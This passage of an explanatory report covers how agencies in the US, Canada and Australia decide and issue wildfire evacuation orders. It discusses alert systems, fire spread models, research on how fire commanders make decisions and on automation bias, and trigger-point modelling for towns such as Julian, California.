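# How fire agencies use AI and prediction tools to order evacuations and fight wildfires

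## Who decides in a wildfire, and what the tools tell them

Wildfire evacuation means moving people out of a fire's path before it reaches them or cuts off their roads. In the United States, Canada and Australia, public officials order or recommend it, usually on the advice of the fire service. Software now helps them detect smoke in camera images, predict where a fire will go next, and send alerts to thousands of phones in an area marked on a map. A person still makes the decision, often within minutes and with incomplete information about the fire. During the Eaton fire of January 2025, for example, evacuation orders for some neighborhoods of Altadena, in Los Angeles County, came long after houses there had burned, according to an Associated Press story in the insurance journal Carrier Management.

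### From ignition to departure

A wildfire evacuation involves eight steps after ignition: detection, confirmation, dispatch, prediction, decision, order, alert and departure. These steps overlap, and a fast fire can force officials to act before anyone has made a prediction.

The first sign of a fire may be a 911 call, a camera image or a satellite reading. A dispatcher, who takes emergency calls and assigns crews, confirms the fire by comparing reports or checking a nearby camera, and often sends engines before it is fully confirmed. The first fire officer to arrive normally becomes the incident commander, the officer in charge of the response, and hands over to more senior officers as the fire grows. Under unified command, several agencies, typically fire and law enforcement, share the role. On a large fire, a fire behavior analyst runs and corrects fire spread models and advises the commander.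 Analysts tend to come with the management teams that take over big fires, so a commander may have no specialist to consult in the first hour. This is largely why automated predictions appeal to agencies.

Once the commander judges that a community is in danger, other officials do much of the remaining work. In California, the sheriff, the elected head of county law enforcement, often issues the evacuation order and sends deputies to knock on doors. Emergency managers, who coordinate support from an emergency operations center away from the fire, often send the public alert.

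Each handover takes time. During the Palisades fire in Los Angeles County, county fire and sheriff's officers picked the areas to clear and told an emergency management employee at the command post. That employee phoned or texted a colleague in the emergency operations center, who updated the alert software and sent the message. The relay took 20 to 30 minutes, according to a review by the consulting firm McChrystal Group, reported by Carrier Management. It had taken 30 to 60 minutes under the county's previous system.

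People are slow to leave, too. Workers drive home to fetch relatives or belongings, parents head for schools, and care homes wait for special vehicles. These delays lengthen the clearance time, which is how long everyone in an area needs to get out after the order. Maranghides and Link (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe the delays in *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*. (WUI stands for wildland-urban interface, the zone where houses meet burnable land.) They base their guidance on the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in and around Paradise, California, in November 2018.

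Their timeline of that fire begins at about 06:15, when it started near a power line in a canyon. It was detected at 06:25. Engines were dispatched at 06:31, and the first arrived 13 minutes later. By 07:20 wind-borne embers were starting new fires, called spot fires, ahead of the front in Concow, a settlement 6 km from the origin. The first spot fire in Paradise ignited at 07:49. Officials had planned to evacuate the town zone by zone, but at 08:03 the scattered spot fires forced them to evacuate all of it at once. The main front arrived at 08:30, and by 09:00 fire had closed the first of the roads out. Instant detection would have saved about ten minutes, while 92 minutes passed between dispatch and the decision to evacuate the whole town.

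### Who can order people out

The officer who knows most about a fire often has no power to order an evacuation. In California, the main statute is the Penal Code's *Section 409.5* (2024). It allows police, sheriff's and highway patrol officers, supervising lifeguards, and state fire, parks and wildlife officers who hold peace-officer status to close a disaster area. It doesn't give city fire captains that power, which helps explain why a fire commander usually requests an evacuation and a sheriff or police chief orders it.

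The section grants the power to close an area, and lawyers infer that this includes the power to order people out. Cal OES, the state's emergency agency, drew that inference in *Legal Guidelines for Flood Evacuation* (1997), and the section it interpreted also covers fires. The governor can also order an evacuation, and so can a city council, a county board of supervisors or anyone they authorize. Cal OES advised local governments to declare a local emergency first, because orders under the state's Emergency Services Act carry extra protection from lawsuits. The agency found it unclear whether officers could force anyone to leave. California's avalanche law expressly permits reasonable force, as CDC's *California Mass Evacuation Laws* notes, but the state's other evacuation laws do not mention force. An unauthorized person who knowingly enters a closed area and stays after being told to leave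 commits a misdemeanor, but that wording fits someone who gets past a roadblock better than a resident who never left home.

California's *Statewide Alert & Warning Guidelines* (2024) define two levels of evacuation notice. An evacuation order means there is an immediate threat to life. It is "a lawful order to leave now," and the area closes to the public. An evacuation warning means there is a potential threat to life or property. People who need more time, including people with disabilities and those with pets or livestock, should leave at the warning. Everyone else should get ready to leave, and Cal OES's *Evacuation Warning vs. Evacuation Order* advises them to assume that an order will follow.

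Canada's provinces have their own rules. In British Columbia, who can order an evacuation depends on its urgency, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Evacuation process*. When people face an immediate threat, an incident commander of the provincial wildfire service can order a "tactical" evacuation under the Wildfire Act. The commander can only recommend a planned, "strategic" evacuation. The local government or First Nation decides, and it must have a state of local emergency in place before it can issue an order. Its statutory power comes from the Emergency and Disaster Management Act, which the province's *Managing Access to Areas Under Evacuation Order Guide* cites. Local authorities also issue the notices in Alberta, according to the Government of Alberta's *Evacuation* (2023). Both provinces call the level below an order an evacuation "alert", roughly what California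 calls a warning.

Australia has no single evacuation law either. McAdam (2022) reviewed every state and territory's statutes in *Exploring the Legal Basis in Australia for Evacuations from Disasters* and found that fire is the only natural hazard with explicit evacuation powers. Floods and tsunamis fall under general emergency law. In New South Wales, the Rural Fire Service appoints the incident controller, the Australian counterpart of the incident commander, for fires in rural districts. Police can also order an evacuation independently, as the legal blog Australian Emergency Law (2018) explains, and McAdam notes that they may use reasonable force. In Victoria, the incident controller usually decides, but any agency's representative may do so when lives are at immediate risk.

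Officers in Victoria also cannot order people to leave a property in which they have a financial interest. *Evacuation orders*, by Disaster Legal Help Victoria, lists examples such as tenants, share farmers and owners of goods in a shop. Officers can stop these people from returning once they leave. Western Australia, by contrast, can fine a person A$25,000 for ignoring a direction under its bushfire law.

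Enforcement of evacuation orders is rare almost everywhere. Australian guidelines treat force as a last resort because removing one unwilling resident ties up officers and exposes them to the fire. The United States formally favors mandatory orders, but McAdam found that prosecutions are extremely rare and that officials regard persuasion as the most effective tool. An order's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on whether people receive it in time and believe it.

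### How an alert reaches a phone

In the United States, a phone alert starts with an alerting authority, a public body with permission to warn people. Depending on local plans, a dispatcher, sheriff's officer, emergency manager or incident commander may send it. The sender outlines the target area and writes the message in alerting software, which converts it to the Common Alerting Protocol, a digital format that lets one message travel over several channels. The software then passes the message to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), the federal gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). IPAWS authenticates the message and routes it to radio, television and weather radio, and to phone carriers as a Wireless Emergency Alert, as FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions About IPAWS* describes.

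The carriers broadcast the alert from cell towers to every compatible phone in the area. Nobody has to sign up, but many county alert systems reach only people who have registered. A broadcast also gets through when the network is overloaded, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert Warning System*. It continues until the alert expires, so people who drive into the area later can still receive it.

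At first, carriers targeted alerts roughly. They chose the towers whose coverage best matched the danger zone, as the Alabama Emergency Management Agency's *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)* (2017) describes, and phones outside the zone received the message too. Newer phones can compare their location with the outline of the target area and suppress alerts meant for somewhere else. A phone will still miss an alert if it is off or in airplane mode, if its owner has opted out, or if its tower is out of service, according to Scott County, Iowa's *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)*. Tower failures matter most in a wildfire. In Los Angeles in January 2025, power cuts and cell tower problems hindered evacuation notices.

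### Detection, prediction and alert software

The tools in this chain fall into three groups, which use machine learning to different degrees. Automated detection uses it most. Developers train neural networks on labeled images of smoke, and the networks scan feeds from fixed cameras and flag likely fires for a person to check. Satellite detection is older and relies mainly on fixed rules that compare the infrared brightness of a patch of ground with that of its surroundings.

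Spread prediction uses much less machine learning. Most of the programs that agencies run during fires are simulations built on equations from decades of laboratory and field experiments. The main recent change is that a new detection or dispatch can start a simulation automatically, whereas an analyst once had to set it up by hand. Machine learning helps with supporting tasks, such as mapping vegetation from satellite images, and researchers are training neural networks to predict spread directly.

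Zone and alert platforms, such as the Genasys software that Los Angeles County used in 2025, consist mostly of maps, databases and messaging systems. They store evacuation zones, which are named areas that planners draw before any fire. Officials use the platforms to change a zone's status and notify the people in it.

A camera network may mistake fog or dust for smoke, but a dispatcher can often catch the mistake by looking at the images. An error in a fire simulation is harder to catch, because a map based on the wrong wind looks just as convincing as a correct one.

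A fire spread model starts from the fire's perimeter, its mapped outer edge, and computes how fast each part will advance. Most American models use an equation that Richard Rothermel of the US Forest Service published in 1972. Its short form is R = R₀(1 + φw + φs), where R is the rate of spread, R₀ is the rate on flat ground in still air, and φw and φs are the added effects of wind and slope. R₀ is the heat that reaches the unburned fuel divided by the heat needed to ignite it, so dry grass gives a high value and damp logs a low one. If R₀ is 1 meter a minute, φw is 15 and φs is 4, the fire advances 20 meters a minute. One common method then treats each point on the perimeter as a small new fire and grows an ellipse from it, longest in the direction that wind and slope favor. The outer edge of all the ellipses becomes the new perimeter, and the program repeats the step with the next period's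 weather. Other programs divide the land into cells and find the earliest time fire can reach each one. Both methods produce a map of arrival times. An agency can also run the model hundreds of times with slightly different weather to estimate the chance that fire reaches a given place.

Maranghides and Link doubt that such maps are yet reliable at the scale an evacuation needs. Developers built wildland models for fires that last days, but a town may have only minutes or hours. Long-range spotting may barely change a large wildfire's final size, but it can ignite a town well before the front arrives. Standard American fuel maps also class built-up land as unburnable, so a model that uses them unmodified stops the fire at the edge of town. An error of 15 degrees in the direction of spread shifts the predicted path by about 270 meters after one kilometer and 2.7 kilometers after ten, which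 is enough to wrongly predict whether the fire will reach a small town. Errors also accumulate, because the fire model depends on the weather forecast, and the estimate of who can still get out depends on the fire model.

### Too late or for nothing

An evacuation order that comes too late leaves people in their homes or on the road when the fire arrives. Maranghides and Link count 23 occasions in the first 26 hours of the Camp Fire when flames overtook or trapped people. Seventeen of those occasions involved civilians, up to 500 in all, seven of whom died.

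Agencies can also make the opposite error and evacuate a community that the fire never reaches. Businesses close, families pay for somewhere to stay, and the move itself can harm hospital patients and people with disabilities. People who have evacuated from a fire that never arrived may also be slower to leave next time. But Maranghides and Link object to calling every such evacuation unnecessary, because a small change in the fire could have sent it directly into the community.

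If an evacuation costs C and would prevent a loss of L should the fire arrive, an order is worthwhile once the chance of arrival exceeds C divided by L. Where L includes many deaths, even a small chance is enough. However, the chance of arrival is uncertain and C is poorly known. Maranghides and Link call for economic studies of repeated evacuations. For hurricanes, which usually give days of notice, US emergency managers have a national decision tool with clear time thresholds. For wildfires, Maranghides and Link found little or no standard guidance on when to order people out, so the incident commander or another official has to judge. The State of California tells officials not to delay a warning because information is incomplete or because they fear it will cause panic.

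British Columbia has a rough formula for how far ahead of a fire officials should announce an evacuation order. They add up the time needed for paperwork, mobilizing the people who will give notice, notifying residents and the evacuation itself, then add 120 minutes as a contingency. In Paradise, the first spot fire in town started only 94 minutes after the ignition, which is less than the contingency alone. McAdam, citing Australia's national evacuation handbook, notes that leaving can be more dangerous than staying when a fire is that close. Officials may then have to direct people to the nearest open ground instead.

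## How fire commanders make decisions: research since the 1980s

A commander at a fire often has less than a minute to decide, which is too little time to list the options, score each one against several criteria and pick the highest total, as classical decision theory describes. In 1985 the US Army, which was developing computer aids for its own officers, paid the psychologist Gary Klein's small research firm to find out what experienced fire commanders do instead. The research led to the recognition-primed decision model, which has direct consequences for the kind of software a commander can use.

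### Interviews with 26 fire officers

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) is the full account of a study first presented in 1986. The researchers interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis, who averaged 23 years of experience. Each officer talked through a demanding incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked about every point at which somebody could have acted differently. The interviews yielded 32 incidents and 156 decision points.

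The researchers had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options, and they asked about comparisons first. The commanders insisted they had rarely made any. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (ShadowBox Training, 2025) recounts that the first fire chief Klein interviewed warned him, "I don't make decisions." Commanders compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points, or about 12%. At 127 points (81%), they recognized the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what to do. At the other 11, they had to invent a response to an unfamiliar problem. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

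### Recognition-primed decisions, step by step

The commander first recognizes the scene as a familiar type. Commanders who have fought hundreds of house fires merge them in memory into a general pattern of usual layouts, dangers and remedies, which Klein and his team call a prototype. Once commanders have matched the scene to a prototype, they know which goals are realistic, which cues to watch and what should happen next, and they have a usual response ready.

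The commander considers that response first, without comparing it with others. If there is time, he or she imagines carrying it out in this particular place. If the commander expects it to work, he or she gives the order. If the commander foresees a problem, he or she adjusts the plan, or drops it and considers the next most typical response.

One officer in the study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. A second device, a strap, had the same problem. He tried to think of another way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which fasten from behind, and ordered one. All this took under a minute, and he never compared one option with another. The belt was too big, and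 the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realized afterward that a plain rope would have been better. Under the model, recognition quickly produces a workable action, but not necessarily the best one.

Commanders' expectations of how a fire will behave matter as much as the actions they choose. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the base of the fire, with little effect. The room was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense," but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

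### Does the model hold for wildfires?

The 1985 interviews have limits. The officers described their thoughts from memory, sometimes years later. The researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been, and they did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They also did not measure whether the decisions were good. Most of the incidents were building fires. The researchers offered their model as a hypothesis to test.

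In one incident in the study, a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station in midwinter, and the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Crews from six small towns responded, and none of their chiefs had seen anything like it. They argued for two days over what to do, then took a third day off from fighting the fire to plan. The fire burned for a week, and they contained it largely because they brought in consultants who knew such fires. Without experience of such fires to draw on, the chiefs compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents.

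Forest fires fall between these extremes. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) describes a 4,000-person response to a group of fires that burned more than 25,000 acres. Two observers lived with the command teams for eight days, and the researchers questioned 17 senior members about 110 decisions. The commanders made 51% of the decisions by recognition alone and compared possible actions in 45%. Some of the drop in recognition since 1985 reflects stricter coding. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour, though nearly a third took less than 30 seconds.

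Commanders compared options 38% of the time when a decision fell within their own job, such as where to dig a fire line, and 61% of the time when they had to negotiate with other parts of the organization or with outsiders. An evacuation order looks more like a negotiation, since it usually involves a sheriff and an emergency manager as well as the fire commander. Commanders probably rely less on recognition when ordering an evacuation than when deciding where to place a hose.

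Wildland commanders also saw little of the fire themselves, and in 88% of the decisions they depended on recent reports from other people. One supervisor, working with 80 people between steep ridges in thick smoke, learned that his radio network was about to go down as the fire was picking up. He chose a creek bed as a refuge and briefed the crews on how to reach it. Soon afterward, an observer reported a puff of smoke on their side of the ridge, and another report put smoke below them. He sent everyone down to the creek at once, and they reached it safely.

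More recent video evidence casts doubt on how often commanders imagine an action before taking it. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 British incident commanders at 33 emergencies, including house fires, road crashes and storm damage. They classified the commanders' activity as assessing, planning or acting, then reviewed the footage with each commander within a day. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander's first step after assessment was action. Incidents averaged 17 periods of action and between five and six of planning. The commanders seldom showed signs of anticipating how the situation would develop.

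The video supports the recognition part of the model better than the imagining part, though a camera could miss quick, silent imagining. This is worrying for evacuations, because an evacuation order depends on where the fire will be in an hour or two. A commander who reacts well to what is visible may still give the order too late.

### When a commander's intuition deserves trust

Experienced people can be confident and wrong. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, spent much of his career documenting such errors, while Klein studied the successes of experts. When the two examined their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that professional intuition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that observable cues have stable links to what happens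 next, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time, with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Kahneman and Klein rate firefighting as fairly regular. A building about to collapse probably shows early signs that a commander can learn to recognize, whereas stock prices offer traders no comparable signs. They add that expertise can vary between tasks within one job. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict ordinary temperature and rainfall better than hail. Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because a lucky guess can feel the same as a skilled judgment. As one example of missing experience, they cite a crew facing a skyscraper fire in which the structure's heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged.

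An extreme wind-driven wildfire only partly meets the condition of regularity. Strong dry wind, steep ground and parched grass reliably make a fire fast, so an experienced commander can anticipate that danger. It is much harder to predict where embers will land and which ones will set a house alight. In the Camp Fire, embers had set parts of Paradise alight well before the main front arrived. A commander watching the front, a sensible cue in an ordinary fire, would have been looking in the wrong place. It is reasonable to trust an experienced officer's sense that a fire is dangerous, but much less reasonable to trust their sense that it will not reach a particular neighborhood tonight.

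Commanders get worse feedback from such fires. They may face only a few in a career, and the outcomes are hard to learn from. If officials hold off on evacuating and the town survives, they may have judged well or the wind may have dropped. If they order people out and the fire turns away, many residents will call it a false alarm. After years of fires that stopped short of houses, a commander can come to expect the next one to do the same. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience.

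Commanders facing a rare kind of fire may also reason from a single fire they remember, as commanders at the 2025 Eaton fire did when they used the 1993 Kinneloa fire as a guide. The urban officers in the 1985 study rarely drew on a specific past event, doing so at only three decision points, because they had seen so many similar fires that none stood out. Klein and his colleagues expected less experienced people to make such comparisons more often, and almost everyone has little experience of the worst fires.

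### What kind of aid would fit

Klein and colleagues predicted from their interviews that commanders under time pressure would either ignore software that offered them options or perform worse with it. They thought software that gave commanders a better picture of the situation would help. They did not test these predictions, but their reasoning has some merit. A commander has to compare the entries in a ranked list to check it, and the officers they interviewed had no time to compare options.

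A better design would start from the cues commanders already use. Since most of their information comes from other people, a map should show who reported each part of the fire's edge and how long ago. It should also make it obvious when the fire departs from the prediction. Suppose a fire spread model puts the front at a ridge at 3:00 p.m., but a camera shows flames there at 2:15. Software could mark that gap immediately, before anyone knows the cause, but a tool that replaced the old prediction without notice would hide it. The same kind of signal saved the crew in the house with the burning basement.

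Official guidance in the United States still includes comparing options. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Making Sound and Timely Decisions* tells fire leaders to assess the situation, seek information and "weigh options" before they act, within the time available. It acknowledges that they may go through this cycle subconsciously.

SurfNet's *Impact of Increasing Situation Awareness Information Fidelity on Command Decision Making* covers tests of a display that gave a Canadian command center the live locations of its field staff. More detailed information improved awareness, and improved performance when the workload was very low or very high, but it may also have increased micromanagement. Micromanagement is a risk for fire commanders too. In the 1985 study, one commander got caught up in a rescue and went into the burning building himself, and communications and equipment placement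 outside suffered.

### Following a wrong aid and ignoring a right one

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A person with this bias may follow bad advice or miss a problem because the system has not flagged it. The opposite error, disuse, is ignoring an aid when it is right. Researchers often use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use algorithms.

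*Seeing is believing?* (McGuirl, Sarter and Woods, 2008) comes closest to testing over-reliance in a fire command post. Eight incident commanders worked through a simulated disaster with live video from a drone. Nearly all of them missed important changes that were outside the picture but could be learned from more traditional sources. They trusted the video too much, searched less for other information and considered fewer explanations. The sample was small, and because the video gave no advice, the study tested misplaced trust in a display more than obedience to a machine. Commanders could easily make the same mistake with a sharp, frequently updated fire map that leaves out a new spot fire.

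The larger and newer experiments come from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. People were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. Alert software should therefore make changing a suggested evacuation area as easy as accepting it.

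These results may exaggerate the danger for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their expertise, and where experts did show bias on such tasks, it was much weaker. But most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict something, and prediction, including predicting a fire's path, is hard enough to make people rely on the machine.

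Military evidence supports the same conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public in an experiment. The military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias, which the authors take as a sign that education and training can reduce this bias. Fire officers also train for command, so they might do equally well, but a military experiment cannot show whether they would.

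One remedy is to withhold the system's predictions when they are uncertain. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, this reduced the harm from bad AI advice overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition that was present. The equivalent in a wildfire would be a tired official assuming that a blank area on a prediction map is safe. Maps should clearly label any area where a forecast has been withheld.

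False alarms can lead to disuse, even when a tool misses no disasters. Suppose a tool assesses 100 fires near a town and warns that 10 will reach it. Only two of the 100 do, and both were among the 10. The tool caught both disasters, but eight of its ten warnings were false, and a commander who has lived through several false warnings may ignore the next one. Kahneman and Klein observe that organizations often resist formal aids, even when a person still makes the decision. Some of that resistance is justified, because many tools work less well in the field than they did in development. Agencies that want commanders to trust a tool for the right reasons need to show them its record, including misses and false alarms.

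### The case for overruling intuition

Supporters of structured analysis accept that intuition is weak in rare fires and conclude that calculation should replace it. Their evidence goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing expert forecasts with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every one. In a later review of 136 studies, which Kahneman and Klein summarize, formulas did better in 63, experts in eight, and 65 showed no difference. Most of these studies were in medicine and clinical psychology.

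Formulas outperform human judgment largely because they are consistent. In one experiment, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and a researcher built formulas that copied how each clinician had weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because people given the same facts twice often reach different answers. By the same reasoning, an agreed probability threshold for evacuation would give the same result at three in the morning as at noon. It would also be unaffected by a tendency that Klein and colleagues noticed in fire commanders to keep fighting a fire after they should have given it up. US federal agencies have applied this reasoning by building structured risk analysis into their planning for large fires.

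The argument for formulas is strong for decisions that recur often and leave good records. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Extreme fires offer few similar cases, and the same shortage weakens the commander's intuition. A fire simulation partly avoids this problem because it can model a fire unlike any before it, but its developers still need past fires to check it against. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising algorithms, but warn that supervisors become passive once an algorithm is making the decisions.

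Commanders can also structure their thinking without a computer. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has failed badly and spends two minutes writing down why. A command team could do this with a decision not to evacuate. Training may help too. In *Goal-oriented training affects decision-making processes*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015) tested a method meant to make commanders form explicit plans. It changed how they made decisions in virtual and simulated emergencies. The study involved 48 commanders from 11 British fire services, and the training lasted an hour, according to Wildfire Today.

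Analysis and intuition conflict most when a commander has to do both in the same few minutes, but often the analysis can be done earlier. The supervisor above the creek had worked out his escape route and briefed his crews while he still had time to think. When the report of smoke below them came in, he only had to recognize it as the signal to leave.

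## Calculating when to order an evacuation: trigger points since 2005

When a fire reaches an agreed place, which fire crews call a trigger point, it is time to leave. Crews usually choose a ridge, road or river, because people can see when the fire crosses one. During the Waldo Canyon fire in Colorado on June 26, 2012, firefighters used a ridgeline above the Mountain Shadows neighborhood as a trigger point, according to Li, Cova and Dennison's *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models* (2018).

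However, the time people have to leave after a fire reaches a landmark depends on how fast the fire spreads. If a ridge is 4 km from the nearest house, a fire moving at 2 km/h takes two hours to get there, and one moving at 8 km/h takes half an hour. Mitchell, Gwynne and colleagues, in *Integrating wildfire spread and evacuation times to design safe triggers*, object that people often pick landmarks arbitrarily, without a safety margin or considering how fast the fire will spread. Since 2005, researchers have instead started with the time people need to leave and computed how far away the fire must be when the order goes out.

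### Computing the boundary

Thomas Cova, a geographer at the University of Utah, introduced the method with three colleagues in 2005. They applied it to a fire crew injured in the 1996 Calabasas fire in Southern California, mapping the places from which fire could have reached the crew within 15, 30 or 45 minutes. In 2007 his group extended the method to whole towns with a program called WUIVAC (Wildland-Urban Interface Evacuation). Li, Cova and Dennison (2015) set out the method's three steps in *A household-level approach to staging wildfire evacuation warnings using trigger modeling*.

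First, WUIVAC splits the land into square cells, and fire behavior software uses the fuel, slope and wind to compute how fast fire would leave each cell in eight directions. Second, WUIVAC divides the distance between neighboring cells by that speed to get the travel time in each direction. In a west wind, for example, fire might take 10 minutes to cross a 500-meter cell heading east and 60 minutes heading west.

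The third step calculates how long a fire would take to reach the town from every cell on the map, since officials planning an evacuation don't know where the fire will start. An ordinary simulation adds up travel times outward from a known ignition. WUIVAC instead works outward from the town with the links reversed, so that the fire's travel time from A to B is assigned to the link from B to A. This gives the travel times from all the cells in one search.

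The search uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes. The edge of town starts with a time of zero. The program repeatedly takes the unfinished cell with the lowest total time and, for each neighbor, adds the link time to that total. When two routes lead to the same cell, it keeps the lower total. If fire would take 90 minutes to come straight through damp forest but only 55 to go around through grass, the cell gets 55.

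The trigger boundary is the line on which

fire travel time = clearance time × safety factor.

With the link times above, a clearance time of three hours and a safety factor of 1, the boundary lies 18 cells (9 km) west of town but only three cells (1.5 km) east. It extends farthest upwind because fire spreads fastest downwind.

### How much time a town needs

Suppose a town has 3,000 cars and two lanes out, and each lane carries 750 cars an hour. Driving everyone out takes 3,000 ÷ (2 × 750) = 2 hours. If it takes 30 minutes to alert everyone and another 30 for people to get ready, the clearance time is 3 hours. The boundary should then be 6 km from the town for a fire moving steadily at 2 km/h, and 18 km for one moving at 6 km/h. A safety factor of 1.25 increases these distances to 7.5 and 22.5 km.

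With these inputs, the evacuation would take at most three hours, because the stages overlap. Some families are already on the road while others are packing, and some are packing before their neighbors have heard the alert. A real evacuation could take longer, since a crash or thick smoke could cut the flow well below 750.

The three hours also start only when the alert goes out, so planners have to add any relay delay to the clearance time or move the boundary outward. A fire moving at 6 km/h covers 2 to 3 km during a relay of 20 to 30 minutes, like the one in the Palisades fire.

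### The boundaries around Julian, California

The WUIVAC team tested the program on Julian, a mountain town in San Diego County. Julian and neighboring Whispering Pines together had about 1,600 residents. In October 2003 the Cedar fire burned west through the county until the wind reversed and drove it back toward Julian.

The team took the strongest wind recorded from each of 16 directions over eight fire seasons at a nearby weather station. For each wind, they drew boundaries where a fire would be one, two and three hours away. They assumed an evacuation would take two hours, so an order given when the fire crossed the three-hour line would leave an hour to spare. People would have to leave immediately if the fire had reached the two-hour line, and they might be safer sheltering than driving once it was inside the one-hour line.

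In strong west and southwest winds, the three-hour line lay up to 15 km from town, because the land on that side is covered in grass and shrubs and slopes up toward Julian. The line stayed close to town on the north and south, partly because winds from those directions are weaker and the forest floor holds less fuel. The model also left out spotting and fires in the treetops, which the researchers acknowledged made the boundaries in forest too small.

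Even 15 km may be too little. In the early hours of October 26, 2003, the Cedar fire ran about 19 km in three hours through similar vegetation. At that speed, a fire would cover 15 km in under two and a half hours. The wind at the Cedar fire's front may well have been stronger than any the station had recorded in eight years, so a "worst case" based on a short weather record can underestimate a real fire.

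Roads need their own trigger boundaries, because a fire can close an exit before it reaches any houses. Julian has three main highways out. The team mapped an area of 820 hectares from which a fire could reach all three within an hour. The area from which a fire could reach them within three hours was more than 14 times as large.

Computed boundaries are also hard to use on the ground because nobody can see them and smoke often hides the fire's edge. The researchers therefore moved one three-hour line to nearby roads and streams, mostly farther out. This made the line recognizable but enlarged the area inside it by almost half, from 11,640 to 17,250 hectares, so more fires would cross it without reaching the town. Li, Cova and Dennison (2017), in *Using reverse geocoding*, automated the search for such landmarks. Their method looks up named features near the boundary, finds the most prominent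 by computing where each is visible from, and estimates how much warning each would give.

### Simulating the traffic

In a 2018 study, Li and colleagues replaced the two hours assumed for Julian with estimates from a traffic simulation. They placed 744 households on a map of the town's roads and sent every car out by the western highway, as if a fire were approaching from the southeast. Households had an average of two cars in one scenario and four in the other. They left at random times up to 80 minutes after the warning, most around the middle of that period. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how long different shares of the evacuees took to reach safety.

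| Share of evacuees safe | Two cars per household | Four cars per household |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45–53 minutes | 69–75 minutes |
| 50% | 78–88 minutes | 139–151 minutes |
| 75% | 113–128 minutes | 210–229 minutes |
| 95% | 141–160 minutes | 268–292 minutes |

When the number of cars doubled, the longest time needed to get 95% out rose from 160 minutes to 292. The researchers used 95% so that one very late car would not determine the boundary for the whole town, but the remaining 5% is about 37 of the 744 households.

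The results also show how much the stages overlap. In the four-car scenario, half of the roughly 3,000 cars got out in the 147 minutes or so between the 25% and 75% marks, so the highway carried about 600 cars an hour. At that rate, 95% of the cars in the two-car scenario would need about 140 minutes on the road. Adding the 80 minutes before the last household left gives 220 minutes, but the simulated average was 149. The same rate suggests that 750 cars per lane an hour is optimistic for some mountain roads. At 600 per lane, the 3,000 cars in the earlier example would need two and a half hours instead of two.

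The number of usable exits matters as much as the number of cars. Cova's *Wildfire Evacuation Modeling and Analysis* (2014) includes a quick measure of this, the number of households divided by the number of exits. The simulated Julian has 248 households per exit when all three highways are open and 744 when only one is.

Li and colleagues gave each boundary a probability, equal to the share of runs in which the evacuation finished in time. To get 95% out, a 149-minute boundary was enough in 58% of the two-car runs, and a 160-minute boundary was enough in all of them. That 100% applies only to the simulated conditions, in which everyone was at home, received the warning at the same moment, obeyed it and took the shortest route. On a school day, or with smoke across the highway, the evacuation could take much longer.

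The researchers then simulated a fire that started 4 km from the houses. When the warning went out as the fire reached the boundary meant to get 25% of people to safety, the nearest car in one two-car run was 128 meters from the flames when the fire reached town. With the 95% boundary, the nearest car was 9.7 km away. The test shows the value of an earlier warning, but it could not reveal errors in the fire forecast, because the researchers used the same spread rates to draw the boundary and to simulate the fire.

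Warning people in stages can shorten the queues. In a 2015 study, Li and colleagues computed a separate boundary for each house, so that officials could warn the households with the least time first and group the rest into zones.

### From one line to a range of probabilities

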